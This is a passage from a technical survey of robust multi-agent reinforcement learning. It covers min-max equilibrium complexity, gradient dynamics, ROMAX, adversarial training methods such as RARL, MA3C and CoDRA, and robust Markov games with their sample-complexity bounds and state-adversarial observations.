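The difficulty of finding an equilibrium also depends on the number of agents on each side. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) considers two opposed teams whose members share a goal but randomise independently. With one player on each side, linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly. With several players against one, as when predators chase a single prey, the problem is complete for CLS, a subclass of PPAD that also has no known fast algorithm.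 With two or more on each side, the problem is as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game. M3DDPG avoids this complication by having each agent treat all the others as one coordinated adversary. This simplifies the problem but makes it more pessimistic, because a coordinated group can do at least as much harm as the same agents acting independently.

These theorems concern the hardest functions that fit the assumptions, and a trained critic may be far easier. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues also note that finding a suitable local solution takes only a polynomial number of queries if $f$ is convex in the adversary's choice, because descent then cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

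### Gradient steps that spiral outwards

The simplest way to look for a solution is for both players to take gradient steps at the same time. This can fail even on $f(x,y)=xy$, whose only solution is $(0,0)$. With step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+\eta x_k .$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{k+1}^2+y_{k+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x_k^2+y_k^2).$$

Every step takes the players further from the solution. With $\eta=0.1$ they circle it about once every 63 steps, and in 1,000 steps their distance from it grows from 1 to about 145. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the method diverges on this function for any positive step size. Reducing the step size during training does not make the method converge, because the factor $1+\eta^2$ never falls below 1. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*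 (2018) describes the same outward spiral for a broader family of methods.

Ordinary minimisation avoids this problem because, with a suitable step size, each step lowers the function, so the function's value measures progress. In a min-max problem, a step that helps one player hurts the other. Bernasconi and Castiglioni tie their hardness result to the lack of a similar measure of progress for simultaneous gradient steps. This lack also fits the cycling that practitioners often see.

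If the players take turns, with the adversary moving first and the agent responding to its new position, they no longer drift outwards on $xy$ (for $\eta<2$), but they circle the solution without ever reaching it.

A better remedy is to look ahead. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and uses them to make the real step from the original point. On $xy$ this multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 for any step size under 1. With $\eta=0.1$, 1,000 steps reduce a distance of 1 to about 0.007. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent avoids the second gradient computation by reusing the previous one:

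$$x_{k+1}=x_k-2\eta\,\nabla_x f(x_k,y_k)+\eta\,\nabla_x f(x_{k-1},y_{k-1}),$$

with the signs reversed for $y$. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, explain why both work. They approximate the proximal point method, which uses the gradient at the point where the step will land. That method multiplies the squared distance on $xy$ by $1/(1+\eta^2)$, almost exactly the extragradient factor when $\eta$ is small.

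Mokhtari and colleagues prove convergence for bilinear functions such as $xy$ and for functions that are strongly convex in one player's variables and strongly concave in the other's. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and the query bounds rule out a proof of efficient convergence for all smooth functions.

M3DDPG is less prone to this kind of cycling than methods that train an adversary, because it recomputes its perturbations at each update. However, its agents all learn at the same time, so they can still cycle as they adapt to one another's policies.

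### Repeating the inner step

The most direct improvement on M3DDPG is to take several gradient steps towards the worst action, returning to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Sun and colleagues reject this as "computationally prohibitive" because the search has to run inside every update of every agent, but they give no timings. In the StarCraft measurements reported earlier, M3DDPG's single step added 0.13 seconds to MADDPG's 0.28 seconds per epoch. If each further step took as long, training with ten steps would take between five and six times as long as with MADDPG, which is still feasible for small tasks.

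Taking more steps does not get the search out of the wrong local minimum, as we saw with the example critic $Q(b)=4b^4-4b^2+b+1$, but starting from several random points helps. For this critic, about 56% of starting points between −1 and 1 lead to the deeper minimum, so five random starts would all miss it less than 2% of the time.

A random start is much less likely to reach the lowest point when there are more agents. A predator with two teammates and one prey has to consider six numbers, two for each other agent's push. If the critic were a sum of six such curves, one per number, a random start would reach the lowest point only about once in 31 attempts. However long the search runs, the agent is still maximising an upper bound on its worst case.

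### Bounding the critic from below

ROMAX replaces the search with a calculation that gives a lower bound. The calculation relies on the structure of the critic, whose hidden layers alternate between weighted sums and ReLUs, non-linear functions that turn a weighted sum $z$ into $x=\max(0,z)$.

The method first finds limits $l\le z\le u$ for every unit, given the actions that the other agents are allowed. If $l$ and $u$ have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over that range and causes no difficulty. If $l<0<u$, the function has a kink, and ROMAX replaces it with three linear conditions:

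$$x\ge 0,\qquad x\ge z,\qquad x\le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

They enclose a triangle that contains the original function. For example, if $z$ can lie between −1 and 1, the true output at $z=0$ is 0, but the relaxed unit may output anything from 0 to ½. Minimising the relaxed critic is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Every output of the real critic is also possible in the relaxed one, so

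$$\min_{a_{-i}\in\mathcal B}\bar Q_i(\mathbf x,a_i,a_{-i})\;\le\;\min_{a_{-i}\in\mathcal B}Q_i(\mathbf x,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $\bar Q_i$ is the relaxed critic and $\mathcal B$ the set of allowed actions. The difference between the two sides is the relaxation gap. A larger $\mathcal B$ leaves more units with an uncertain sign, so the gap tends to grow with the radius.

Interval arithmetic, a cruder way to get a lower bound, shows the gap clearly. It bounds each term of a formula separately and adds the results. For the example critic with $b$ between −1 and 1, the term $4b^4$ is at least 0, $-4b^2$ is at least −4, $b$ is at least −1, and the constant is 1. The bound is therefore −4, far below the true minimum of −0.74. The formula could reach −4 only if $b$ were 0 in the first term and −1 in the next two.

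The interval bound is too pessimistic, whereas the one-step search was too optimistic. Suppose the agent has a second action worth −1 whatever the other agent does. A true max-min agent keeps the original action, since its worst case is −0.74. An agent that relies on the interval bound switches to the second action, because the bound gives the original action a worst case of −4, even though that outcome cannot happen.

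Restricting the adversary narrows the gap between the interval bound and the true minimum but does not remove it. Within 0.1 of the current action $b=0.3$, the true minimum is 0.86 and the interval bound is 0.57, so the other agent can lower the value by at most 0.11, but the bound allows for a loss of 0.41. Splitting the range also tightens the bound. Dividing −1 to 1 into twenty equal pieces and taking the lowest bound among them gives −1.50 instead of −4. With six numbers, the same division would produce 64 million pieces.

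Sun and colleagues soften the pessimism with a mixing weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. The actor maximises

$$(1-\kappa_i)\,Q_i(\mathbf x,a_i,a_{-i})+\kappa_i\,\min_{a_{-i}\in\mathcal B}\bar Q_i(\mathbf x,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

and the critic's target uses the same mixture. At $\kappa=0$ the algorithm is MADDPG, and at $\kappa=1$ it uses only the lower bound. Sun and colleagues keep $\kappa$ below 1 to stabilise training, because the gap can be large, especially early on.

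The mixture also limits how much the gap can accumulate through the critic's target. If the bound is too low by at most $\Delta$ at each step, the critic can underestimate the return by up to $\kappa\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. ROMAX uses $\gamma=0.99$, so the underestimate can reach $99\kappa\Delta$.

Sun and colleagues describe ROMAX as certifiably robust, but the certificate bounds only the critic's estimate, not the return in the actual game. With $\kappa<1$, the quantity the actor maximises is no longer a lower bound on the worst case. Even at $\kappa=1$, another policy might have a better worst case, because raising the bound guarantees only that the worst case is no lower than the bound. The certificate also covers only the actions in $\mathcal B$, which are close to those the other agents' current policies would choose, with a maximum radius of 0.1 in the experiments.

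That small radius also makes it less clear why ROMAX does better than M3DDPG. On the example critic, a single normalised step finds the exact worst action within a radius of 0.1. If real critics are similarly smooth at that scale, much of ROMAX's advantage may come from its extra pessimism, its mixture of normal and worst-case values, or a badly chosen step size for M3DDPG.

In practice, ROMAX takes a weighted average of two lower bounds, which is faster than solving a linear program at every update. One bound comes from interval arithmetic and the other from a partly linear method called CROWN-IBP. Their average is still a lower bound. In the published settings, interval arithmetic, the looser method, has at least 90% of the weight. But the calculation is fast, and an iteration took only 1.08 times as long as with MADDPG.

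### How ROMAX performed

Sun and colleagues also included ROMAX in the cross-play that compared M3DDPG with MADDPG. The table shows the sum of the average rewards per step against the three kinds of opponent, including opponents trained with the same algorithm.

| Method | Predators | Prey | Predator-prey total | Lone adversary | Team | Physical deception total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.174 | −2.361 | −2.187 | −2.298 | 0.835 | −1.463 |
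| M3DDPG | 0.514 | −2.047 | −1.533 | −2.400 | 0.848 | −1.552 |
| ROMAX | 1.120 | −1.173 | −0.053 | −1.697 | 0.892 | −0.805 |

ROMAX had the highest total in both tasks. Its gain was large in both roles in predator-prey, but almost all of its gain in physical deception came from the lone adversary. In that task, the ROMAX team scored 0.892 and the MADDPG team 0.835, a difference smaller than the MADDPG team's standard error of 0.150.

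In physical deception, the separate pairings show a weakness of ROMAX that does not appear in the totals. Against MADDPG adversaries, the kind that ordinary training produces, the ROMAX team earned 0.338 per step, about 30% less than the MADDPG team's 0.482. Against ROMAX adversaries, the ROMAX team earned 0.283 and the MADDPG team 0.128. The ROMAX team's reward therefore varied much less from opponent to opponent.

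ROMAX prey also kept the highest return against newly trained predators in a test with three seeds. Sun and colleagues suspect that M3DDPG did poorly both there and in physical deception because of its step size, since a value tuned for one task may not suit another. If they are right, the comparison shows that ROMAX is easier to tune, but it is weaker evidence of how M3DDPG would perform with a well-chosen step size.

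### An adversary that learns

A third approach gives the adversary its own policy and trains it by reinforcement learning. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL) did this in 2017 for simulated robots. The adversary applies forces to the robot's body, for example to a walker's feet, and receives the negative of the robot's reward. The two policies train in turns, each for several iterations while the other stays fixed.

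Both the one-step search and convex relaxation use the critic to estimate which action would be worst at one moment. A learned adversary can find a harmful sequence of actions, such as a small push that makes a later push decisive. On a pendulum balanced on a cart, the RARL adversary learned to push in the direction the cart was already moving. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, since the controller could slow the cart down. The simulator also carries out the harmful actions, so the agent learns from their actual consequences instead of a critic's estimates for actions it has rarely seen.

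The researchers trained 50 policies per task and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. RARL policies performed better when masses and friction changed, and against new adversaries trained to disrupt them. With no disturbance, their average reward was higher on four of the five tasks and about equal on the fifth, the pendulum.

That last result implies that ordinary training stopped short of the best nominal policy, since by definition no robust policy can beat that one under nominal conditions. The result is therefore compatible with the usual trade-off between robustness and nominal performance. The RARL paper reports that on hard tasks such as the walker, only a small fraction of ordinary runs ends in a stable gait. An adversary that kept pushing the robot into awkward positions may have helped it learn to recover from them. The gain is therefore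 plausible where ordinary training does poorly, but it gives no reason to expect one where ordinary training already works well.

A learned adversary still only approximates the worst case. It may settle on a weak attack or fail to keep up with the agent, which makes the agent look more robust than it is. Because both sides learn, they can also cycle. The agent adapts to one attack, the adversary switches to another, and the agent loses its defence against the first.

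### Populations of attackers

Training against several adversaries makes it harder for the agent to specialise against one of them. A population also allows softer criteria, such as averaging over the worst few adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues proposed adversarial populations for single-agent control in 2020. Their adversaries start from different random networks, but nothing forces them to stay different. If they all learn the same attack, the population is no better than a single adversary.

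In *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) look for the worst case in cooperative teams whose members send each other messages. Their method, MA3C, trains attackers to falsify the messages. A team of $N$ agents has $N(N-1)$ channels, too many for one attacker to control easily, so MA3C splits the job among $N$ attackers. Each sees what one team member sees and alters the $N-1$ messages that this member sends. The attackers share a reward, the negative of the team's, so attacking is also a cooperative learning problem.

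An evolutionary algorithm maintains a population in which each such group is one member, and selects groups for both the damage they do and how much their behaviour differs. Training alternates between the team and this changing population. Yuan and colleagues report robustness comparable to or better than that of the methods they compared, in tests that included two StarCraft maps and a traffic junction.

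Evolved attackers are better than M3DDPG at finding coordinated attacks far from the team's normal behaviour. The team learns to withstand the attacks that evolution has found, but even a diverse population can miss some, and those may still work. Training also takes more computation, because the attackers have to learn as well as the team.

### Adversaries that are too strong or too weak

In RARL, the limit on the adversary's force acts as the radius of the uncertainty set. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training. If it is too high, the adversary can knock the robot over whatever the robot does, so every action leads to the same poor return and the robot has nothing to learn from. Even below that level, strong forces keep the robot in unusual states, so it gets little practice under normal conditions. Yuan and colleagues limit the size of their message perturbations for the same reason,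 noting that robustness against unlimited perturbations is almost impossible.

A limit that suits a trained robot may be too high for a beginner. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, point out that a RARL adversary can learn faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Morimoto and Doya's older remedy was to charge the adversary for every disturbance, but it requires a suitable price. Lee and Lee instead have the adversary maximise a ratio:

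$$J=\frac{J_1}{J_2},\qquad J_1=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k\gamma^k c_{k+1}\Big],\qquad J_2=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k\gamma^k\lVert w_k\rVert^2\Big].$$

Here $c$ is the controller's cost (a negative reward) and $w$ the disturbing force. The controller minimises the same ratio. For numerical stability, the algorithm works with the logarithm, whose gradient for the adversary is

$$\frac{\nabla J_1}{J_1}-\frac{\nabla J_2}{J_2}.$$

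In CoDRA, the adversary gains from applying more force only if the cost grows by a larger percentage than the squared force. Raising a constant force by 20% raises its square by 44%, so the adversary would not gain if the cost rose by 30%. The algorithm ignores the controller's indirect effect on $J_2$, so the controller's update changes in size but not in direction. CoDRA therefore affects the controller mainly through the disturbances used in training.

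Taken literally, the ratio rewards an adversary for doing almost nothing. If the controller has some cost even without a disturbance, $J$ grows without limit as the force approaches zero. The implementation avoids this by adding 1 to each denominator in the gradient, so the adversary in effect maximises $(1+J_1)/(1+J_2)$. If the cost is $c_0$ without a disturbance and rises by $k$ for every unit of $J_2$, the adversary pushes harder only when $k$ is greater than $1+c_0$. Changing the units of cost or force changes how aggressive the adversary is, so the added 1 acts partly as a trade-off parameter, although Lee and Lee present the method as having none.

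The results, with 20 seeds per method, are mixed. On a double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode with a penalty, CoDRA had a cost of 0.08 with no disturbance, about a thirtieth of the cost of a policy trained in the ordinary way. Under a constant sideways force of 4, it fell in 8% of episodes, while the methods in the main comparison, including RARL, fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, CoDRA fell in 78% of episodes and its advantage was small.

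On an easier single pendulum, CoDRA's cost without a disturbance was 1.91, against 0.61 for ordinary training and 0.59 for RARL. Under the largest force, it came third of six, although the differences from the best method were not statistically significant. Lee and Lee conclude that restraining the adversary helps most where an unrestrained one does the most damage. On the double pendulum, a controller they trained with random forces beat every other baseline in most conditions but did not beat CoDRA, so part of the benefit comes from training with any persistent disturbance.

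The test forces were constant and did not respond to the controller, so these figures measure performance under unfamiliar conditions rather than in the worst case. Lee and Lee also offer no formal guarantee.

*LEAP-CBF* (2026) restrains the adversary by having it look for the disturbance that causes a failure with the least total effort, instead of using its full strength at every step. After each round, the algorithm freezes the adversary's value estimate and trains a fallback controller on undisturbed runs. Both LEAP-CBF and CoDRA train a single controller, so neither has yet been shown to restrain an adversary that controls teammates or opponents.

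## Worst cases over environment dynamics and observations

In a robust Markov game, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities themselves, so the model covers every way in which reality can differ from a simulator, not just a force on a robot's body as in RARL. Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall introduced the model in 2011 as robust stochastic games. Zhang, Sun and colleagues adopted it for multi-agent learning in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020), prompted by racing cars that drove well in simulation but poorly on a real track.

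### The robust Markov game

A robust Markov game has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary one, but each player $i$ has a set $\mathcal P_i$ of transition models that it considers possible. The set usually surrounds a nominal model, such as the simulator. Most of the theory assumes a fixed number of steps $H$ and no discounting. Player $i$ then judges a joint policy $\pi$ by its worst expected return over the set:

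$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P_i}\;\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_{i,h}\,\Big|\,s_1=s\Big].$$

Zhang and colleagues assign the minimisation to an extra player called nature, who works against each agent while the other agents follow $\pi$. A predator in this model can rely on its teammates and guard only against the environment, whereas in M3DDPG it guards against every other agent, including teammates, and takes the environment as given.

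Each player has its own worst case. In a chase, the predator may plan for ground that slows predators while the prey plans for ground that slows prey. These assumptions can't both be right, so the players' worst-case returns can sum to less than zero even if their rewards always sum to zero.

### Rectangularity and the robust backup

Searching over complete transition models would be very slow, so nearly all the theory assumes rectangularity: nature may choose its worst case separately at every state and joint action. The search then splits into many small problems, which an algorithm can solve backwards from the last step:

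$$V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[r_{i,h}(s,a)+\min_{q\in\mathcal P_i(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

The minimum inside the brackets is the robust backup. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026) point out in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* that even the single-agent problem can be NP-hard without rectangularity. A weaker version, s-rectangularity, lets nature choose separately in each state but requires one choice to cover all the actions there. Both versions allow unrealistic worst cases, such as a floor that is slippery on one step and sticky on the next, and this extra freedom is one source of excess caution.

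The backup depends on the shape of the set. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) uses total-variation balls. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. In a ball of radius $\rho$, the worst case moves probability $\rho$ from the best next states to the worst one.

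Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use contamination sets. With probability $1-\theta$ the nominal model determines the next state, and with probability $\theta$ nature does. If $p$ is the nominal distribution and $u$ lists the values of the next states, the robust backup is

$$(1-\theta)\sum_{s'}p(s')\,u(s')+\theta\,\min_{s'}u(s').$$

Suppose a predator's move leads to a catch worth 10 with probability 0.5, a continued chase worth 6 with probability 0.3, or a loss of the prey worth 0 with probability 0.2. The expected value is 6.8. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 lowers it to 5.8, because the worst distribution in the ball shifts 0.1 of probability from the catch to the loss. Contamination with $\theta=0.1$ lowers it only to 6.12, because it shifts a tenth of each outcome's probability to the loss.

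In both papers, nature may also send the predator to states that the move cannot reach under the nominal model. If the worst position on the map is worth −20, the two backups fall to 3.8 and 4.12. A single terrible state therefore lowers the value of every move, however remote that state is.

The last term of the contamination backup is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which action is best. Without that term, the backup is the ordinary one with the future multiplied by an extra $1-\theta$ at every step. Contamination of this kind therefore makes players short-sighted (with $\theta=0.1$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its nominal weight) but gives them no other reason to avoid risky moves. A total-variation ball, by contrast, can affect some moves more than others. For example, nature cannot worsen a move that already leads to the worst state for certain.

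### Robust equilibria

A robust Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies from which no player can raise its own worst-case return by switching alone:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)\;\ge\;V_i^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}(s)\qquad\text{for every player } i,\text{ policy }\pi_i'\text{ and state } s.$$

Zhang and colleagues use Kardeş's theorem to show that a robust Nash equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions and the uncertainty sets are closed and bounded.

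*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) proves that finding a robust equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a single-round game between two players with opposite rewards, where only the rewards are uncertain. Without that uncertainty, a linear program solves such games quickly.

For example, suppose one player's nominal payoff is $A$, the other's is $-A$, and the true payoffs can differ from these by up to $R$. The first player plans for a worst case of $A-R$ and the second for $-A-R$. These add up to $-2R$, so the game they are playing is no longer zero-sum if $R$ varies with their choices.

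| Choices | Nominal payoffs | Uncertainty $R$ | Worst-case payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0, 0 | 1 | −1, −1 |
| Only the second defects | −2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | −5, 0 |
| Only the first defects | 2.5, −2.5 | 2.5 | 0, −5 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 3 | −3, −3 |

The last column is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Any two-player game can arise from a zero-sum one in this way, once we subtract a large enough constant from its payoffs. A fast method for uncertain zero-sum games would therefore also find Nash equilibria in every two-player game, a PPAD-hard problem.

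If $R$ is the same everywhere, each player subtracts a constant and the game stays easy to solve. McMahan and colleagues identify a broader class of uncertainty sets, which they call efficiently player-decomposable, for which zero-sum games have polynomial-time solutions. This class includes the common sets that limit either the largest error or the sum of all errors. They also show that robust equilibria of s-rectangular games are ordinary equilibria of suitably regularised games. Contamination also keeps the game easy to solve, because it only adds a constant at each step. Jiao and Li's algorithm finds approximate robust Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games.

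Most theoretical work on larger games aims for a weaker equilibrium, the robust coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint action and privately tells each player its part. For instance, it might flip a coin to decide which of two predators goes left and which goes right. The joint policy is an equilibrium if no player can raise its worst-case return by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator, though a player may still prefer to disobey after hearing its instruction.

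Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to reach because simple learning rules lead to them. In a repeated game, if each player's average shortfall against its best fixed action shrinks to zero, the players' average joint play approaches the set of these equilibria. However, the players need a common random signal when they act, which a team of separate robots may not have.

### Zhang and colleagues' algorithms

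Zhang and colleagues propose two learning methods for robust Markov games. To simplify the presentation, they let nature choose only the rewards and assume the transitions are correct, though the approach extends to uncertainty in both.

Their Q-learning method keeps a table for every agent. After each step, it uses all the tables to compute an equilibrium of the current one-round game, including nature's choice of rewards, and updates the estimates with the resulting value. Computing these equilibria can be slow. The convergence proof covers two agents and requires every one-round game that comes up in learning to have an equilibrium that either gives both agents their best possible outcome or is one where each agent gains whenever the other deviates. Few games meet this condition, and Zhang and colleagues present the result only as a proof of concept.

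The practical method, R-MADDPG, adds a "nature" network to MADDPG for each agent. This network outputs a reward for every state and joint action, and the critic trains on that reward instead of the observed one. The network is trained to lower the agent's return, while a penalty on the squared difference from the observed reward keeps its output plausible. The penalty's weight controls how far the output can deviate from the observed reward, much as a radius would. With weights of 0.001 and 0.01, the output left the uncertainty set. Weights between 0.1 and 1 generally worked, but the best choice depended on the task.

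The experiments added random noise to the rewards in four particle-world tasks. In keep-away, which here has one agent and one opponent, the measure was the average number of steps per episode that the agent spent on its target. These are the results against opponents trained with MADDPG:

| Agent's training | No noise | Noise level 1 | Noise level 2 | Noise level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 16.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
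| M3DDPG | 16.7 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| R-MADDPG | 5.1 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.4 |

Without noise, R-MADDPG spent about 70% less time on the target than the other methods, a very large loss in exchange for robustness. With strong noise, it was clearly the best. The other tasks did not show such a loss. In cooperative navigation without noise, all three methods succeeded almost every time, and in physical deception R-MADDPG's agents reached the target in 83% of episodes against MADDPG's 87%. R-MADDPG even did better than MADDPG in predator-prey without noise, although the scores varied widely.

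R-MADDPG's result in keep-away also doubled when the noise rose from zero to level 1. A trade-off between nominal and worst-case performance would not produce this increase. One possible explanation is that the penalty weight suited noisy rewards but not exact ones.

The experiments are also a weak test of worst-case planning, because the noise was random and centred on the true reward. A trained policy doesn't take rewards as input, so the noise can only affect how well the agents learn. R-MADDPG's nature network fits many noisy rewards, and its output is probably close to their average. Its critic would then train on a less noisy signal than MADDPG's, so some of the advantage may come from removing noise rather than from pessimism. Training the same network without the adversarial part would have separated these two effects. None of the experiments changed the environment's dynamics.

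### How much data a robust equilibrium needs

Theorists have separately studied how many samples an algorithm needs to find a robust equilibrium. They usually assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action the learner queries. The main obstacle is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. If each player has ten actions, five players have $10^5=100{,}000$ joint actions in every state, and ten players have ten billion.

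Wang's comparison of known results includes two 2024 papers by Shi and colleagues. In the table, $S$ is the number of states, $A_i$ is the number of player $i$'s actions, $A_*$ is the largest $A_i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any player could still gain by deviating. $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and $1/\rho$ (or $1/\theta$), where $\rho$ is the smallest of the players' radii. The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

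| Result | Uncertainty set | Equilibrium | Samples | Action factor, five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, one ball per joint action | Total variation | Nash or correlated | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,000 |
| Shi and colleagues, policy-dependent balls | Total variation around averaged transitions | Coarse correlated | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ | 50 |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination | Coarse correlated | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 50 |
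| Wang | Total variation | Coarse correlated | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ | 10 |

All four rates fall as the radius grows, because $D$ gets smaller. Each robust backup shrinks the differences between the values of future states, so the learner has less to estimate. A large radius makes learning easier, but the rates don't measure how good the resulting policy is.

Before Wang, results that avoided the product of action counts needed either a different uncertainty set or extra conditions, because a total-variation backup is not linear. Wang shows this with a small example in which two next states have values 0 and 1 and the radius is ½. Depending on what the other players do, the game moves with certainty to either the first state or the second, and the two cases are equally likely.

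If nature chooses separately for each joint action, the backup is 0 in the bad case, which nature can't make worse, and ½ in the good case, where nature can move only half of the probability to the bad state. The average is ¼. If the algorithm instead averages the transitions first, each state has probability ½. Nature can then move all of the good state's probability to the bad state, and the backup is 0. Averaging first lets nature use the half of its allowance that would have had no effect in the bad case.

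Shi and colleagues define their policy-dependent balls so that the backup is applied after averaging. This removes the product but makes nature stronger, so the values can only be lower or equal. With contamination, applying the backup before or after averaging gives the same value, $(1-\theta)/2$ in this example, which is why Jiao and Li could adapt an existing algorithm for ordinary games.

Wang keeps the original balls and changes the sampling. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each state, the players repeatedly play a one-round game. Each time, they draw a joint action, and the simulator returns a batch of $n$ next states for it. Each player applies its robust backup to the batch and makes its more successful actions more likely. A single next state would give a biased backup. In the example with a half chance of each state, the backup would be 0 or ½, averaging ¼,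 while the true answer is 0. With a batch, the average error is at most the range of the next states' values divided by $2\sqrt n$, however many states there are. The fourth power of $\varepsilon$ also comes from the batches.

The higher powers matter in practice. Ignoring constants, Wang's rate is lower than that of Shi and colleagues for the same balls only if

$$\frac{\prod_i A_i}{A_*}>\frac{H^2D^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

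With five players who each have ten actions, the left side is 10,000. In a ten-step game with a radius of ½, Wang's rate is lower than the older one for any $\varepsilon$ above about 0.28. If the radius is 0.1 instead, the older rate is lower at every accuracy Wang's theorem covers.

The constants are also large. For 100 states, a radius of ½, an error of 1 in a game with a maximum return of 10, and 95% confidence, Wang's formulas require about 70 trillion simulator calls. That is enough to try every joint action at every state and step nearly 800,000 times. The improvement is in how the number of calls grows with the number of players, and a five-player game is too small to benefit from it.

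Jiao and Li call their method "minimax-optimal", a term that refers here to its sampling rate, not to training against a worst case. They prove that on the hardest games of this type, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $SH^3DA_*/\varepsilon^2$ samples. Their method's rate replaces the largest action count, $A_*$, with the sum of the action counts, so the two rates match if the number of players is fixed. An algorithm can be minimax-optimal in this sense for an ordinary game with no adversary, and the label doesn't indicate how cautious the learned policy will be.

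All four results are for games with a modest number of states. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) addresses larger games with linear function approximation, which estimates values from a limited number of features instead of storing a value for every state. Ghosh and colleagues allow more general function classes, including neural networks, and remove the need for a simulator, so their agents learn only by playing in the nominal environment. Their bound depends on the function class's complexity instead of the number of states and joint actions.

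Agents that learn by playing get no data about states that the nominal environment never reaches, so learning might take exponentially long if nature could send them there. Ghosh and colleagues therefore do not let nature add transitions that are impossible in the nominal environment. This restriction also rules out the remote disasters that lowered every value in the predator example, but it leaves the agents unprepared for anything that cannot happen in the simulator.

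### False observations

So far, the agents have known which state they were in. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members may see a false state. In its state-adversarial Markov game, the agents share a reward and each has its own adversary. Each adversary knows the true state and can show its agent any state from an allowed set, which always includes the true one. The agent acts on the state it sees, but the game continues from the true state.

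Ordinary sensor noise follows a fixed distribution, but the adversaries adapt to the agents' policy, so a change that protects the agents against one deception may expose them to another. For any fixed policy of the agents, some set of deceptions is the most harmful from every state at once. The difficulty arises when the agents look for a best policy in response.

Han and colleagues demonstrate this using a game with two states and two agents, each choosing between two actions at every step. In state 1 the agents earn 1 if their actions match, and in state 2 they earn 1 if their actions differ. Matching actions move the game to the other state, and differing actions keep it in the same state. The adversaries can show the agents either state at any time. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100.

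| Joint policy | Worst case starting in state 1 | Worst case starting in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match in state 1, differ in state 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Always match | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row would earn 100 from either state if the agents observed the true state. The adversaries reduce its return to zero by swapping the two states in the agents' observations. The other three policies ignore the observations, so false ones can't lower their returns.

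No policy is best from both states. To earn 100 from state 2, the agents must never match there. To earn anything from state 1, they must sometimes match when they observe state 1, but then the adversaries can show them state 1 while they are in state 2. Rectangularity avoids this conflict in robust Markov games because it lets the agents solve each state separately. They can't do that here, because an agent's response to an observation applies in every state where the adversaries can show it that observation.

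A Nash equilibrium that holds from every state can fail to exist for the same reason. Each state has its own equilibrium, but these equilibria may require different responses to the same observation. Han and colleagues cite work showing that an equilibrium exists in the special case where the adversary's deceptions match true and false states one to one.

Finite games always have a policy that maximises the *average* worst-case value, weighted by how often the game starts in each state. Han and colleagues call this a robust agent policy. In the example, an adversary that always shows state 1 makes the observations useless, and the values of the two states then add up to 100 under any policy. If both starts are equally likely, the best possible average is therefore 50, and each of the last three policies achieves it. If the game starts in state 2 more often, always differing is best. The average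 can hide a complete failure, because a team that starts in state 1 one time in a hundred would maximise it by accepting a return of zero in those games.

Han and colleagues' algorithm, RMA3C, gives every agent an actor, a critic that sees the true state, and an adversary network that alters the agent's observation within a fixed radius. The actors climb the gradient of the return while the adversaries descend it. These were the average scores with trained adversaries in two cooperative tasks (higher is better):

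| Method | Cooperative navigation | Exchange target |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −538 | −72 |
| M3DDPG | −516 | −71 |
| MAPPO, a standard method for cooperative teams | −572 | −109 |
| RMA3C | −401 | −50 |

M3DDPG, which was not designed for false observations, scored only slightly better than MADDPG, and the difference was well within the spread of the scores. RMA3C had the highest average score in every task with trained adversaries, although the scores in those tasks also varied widely.

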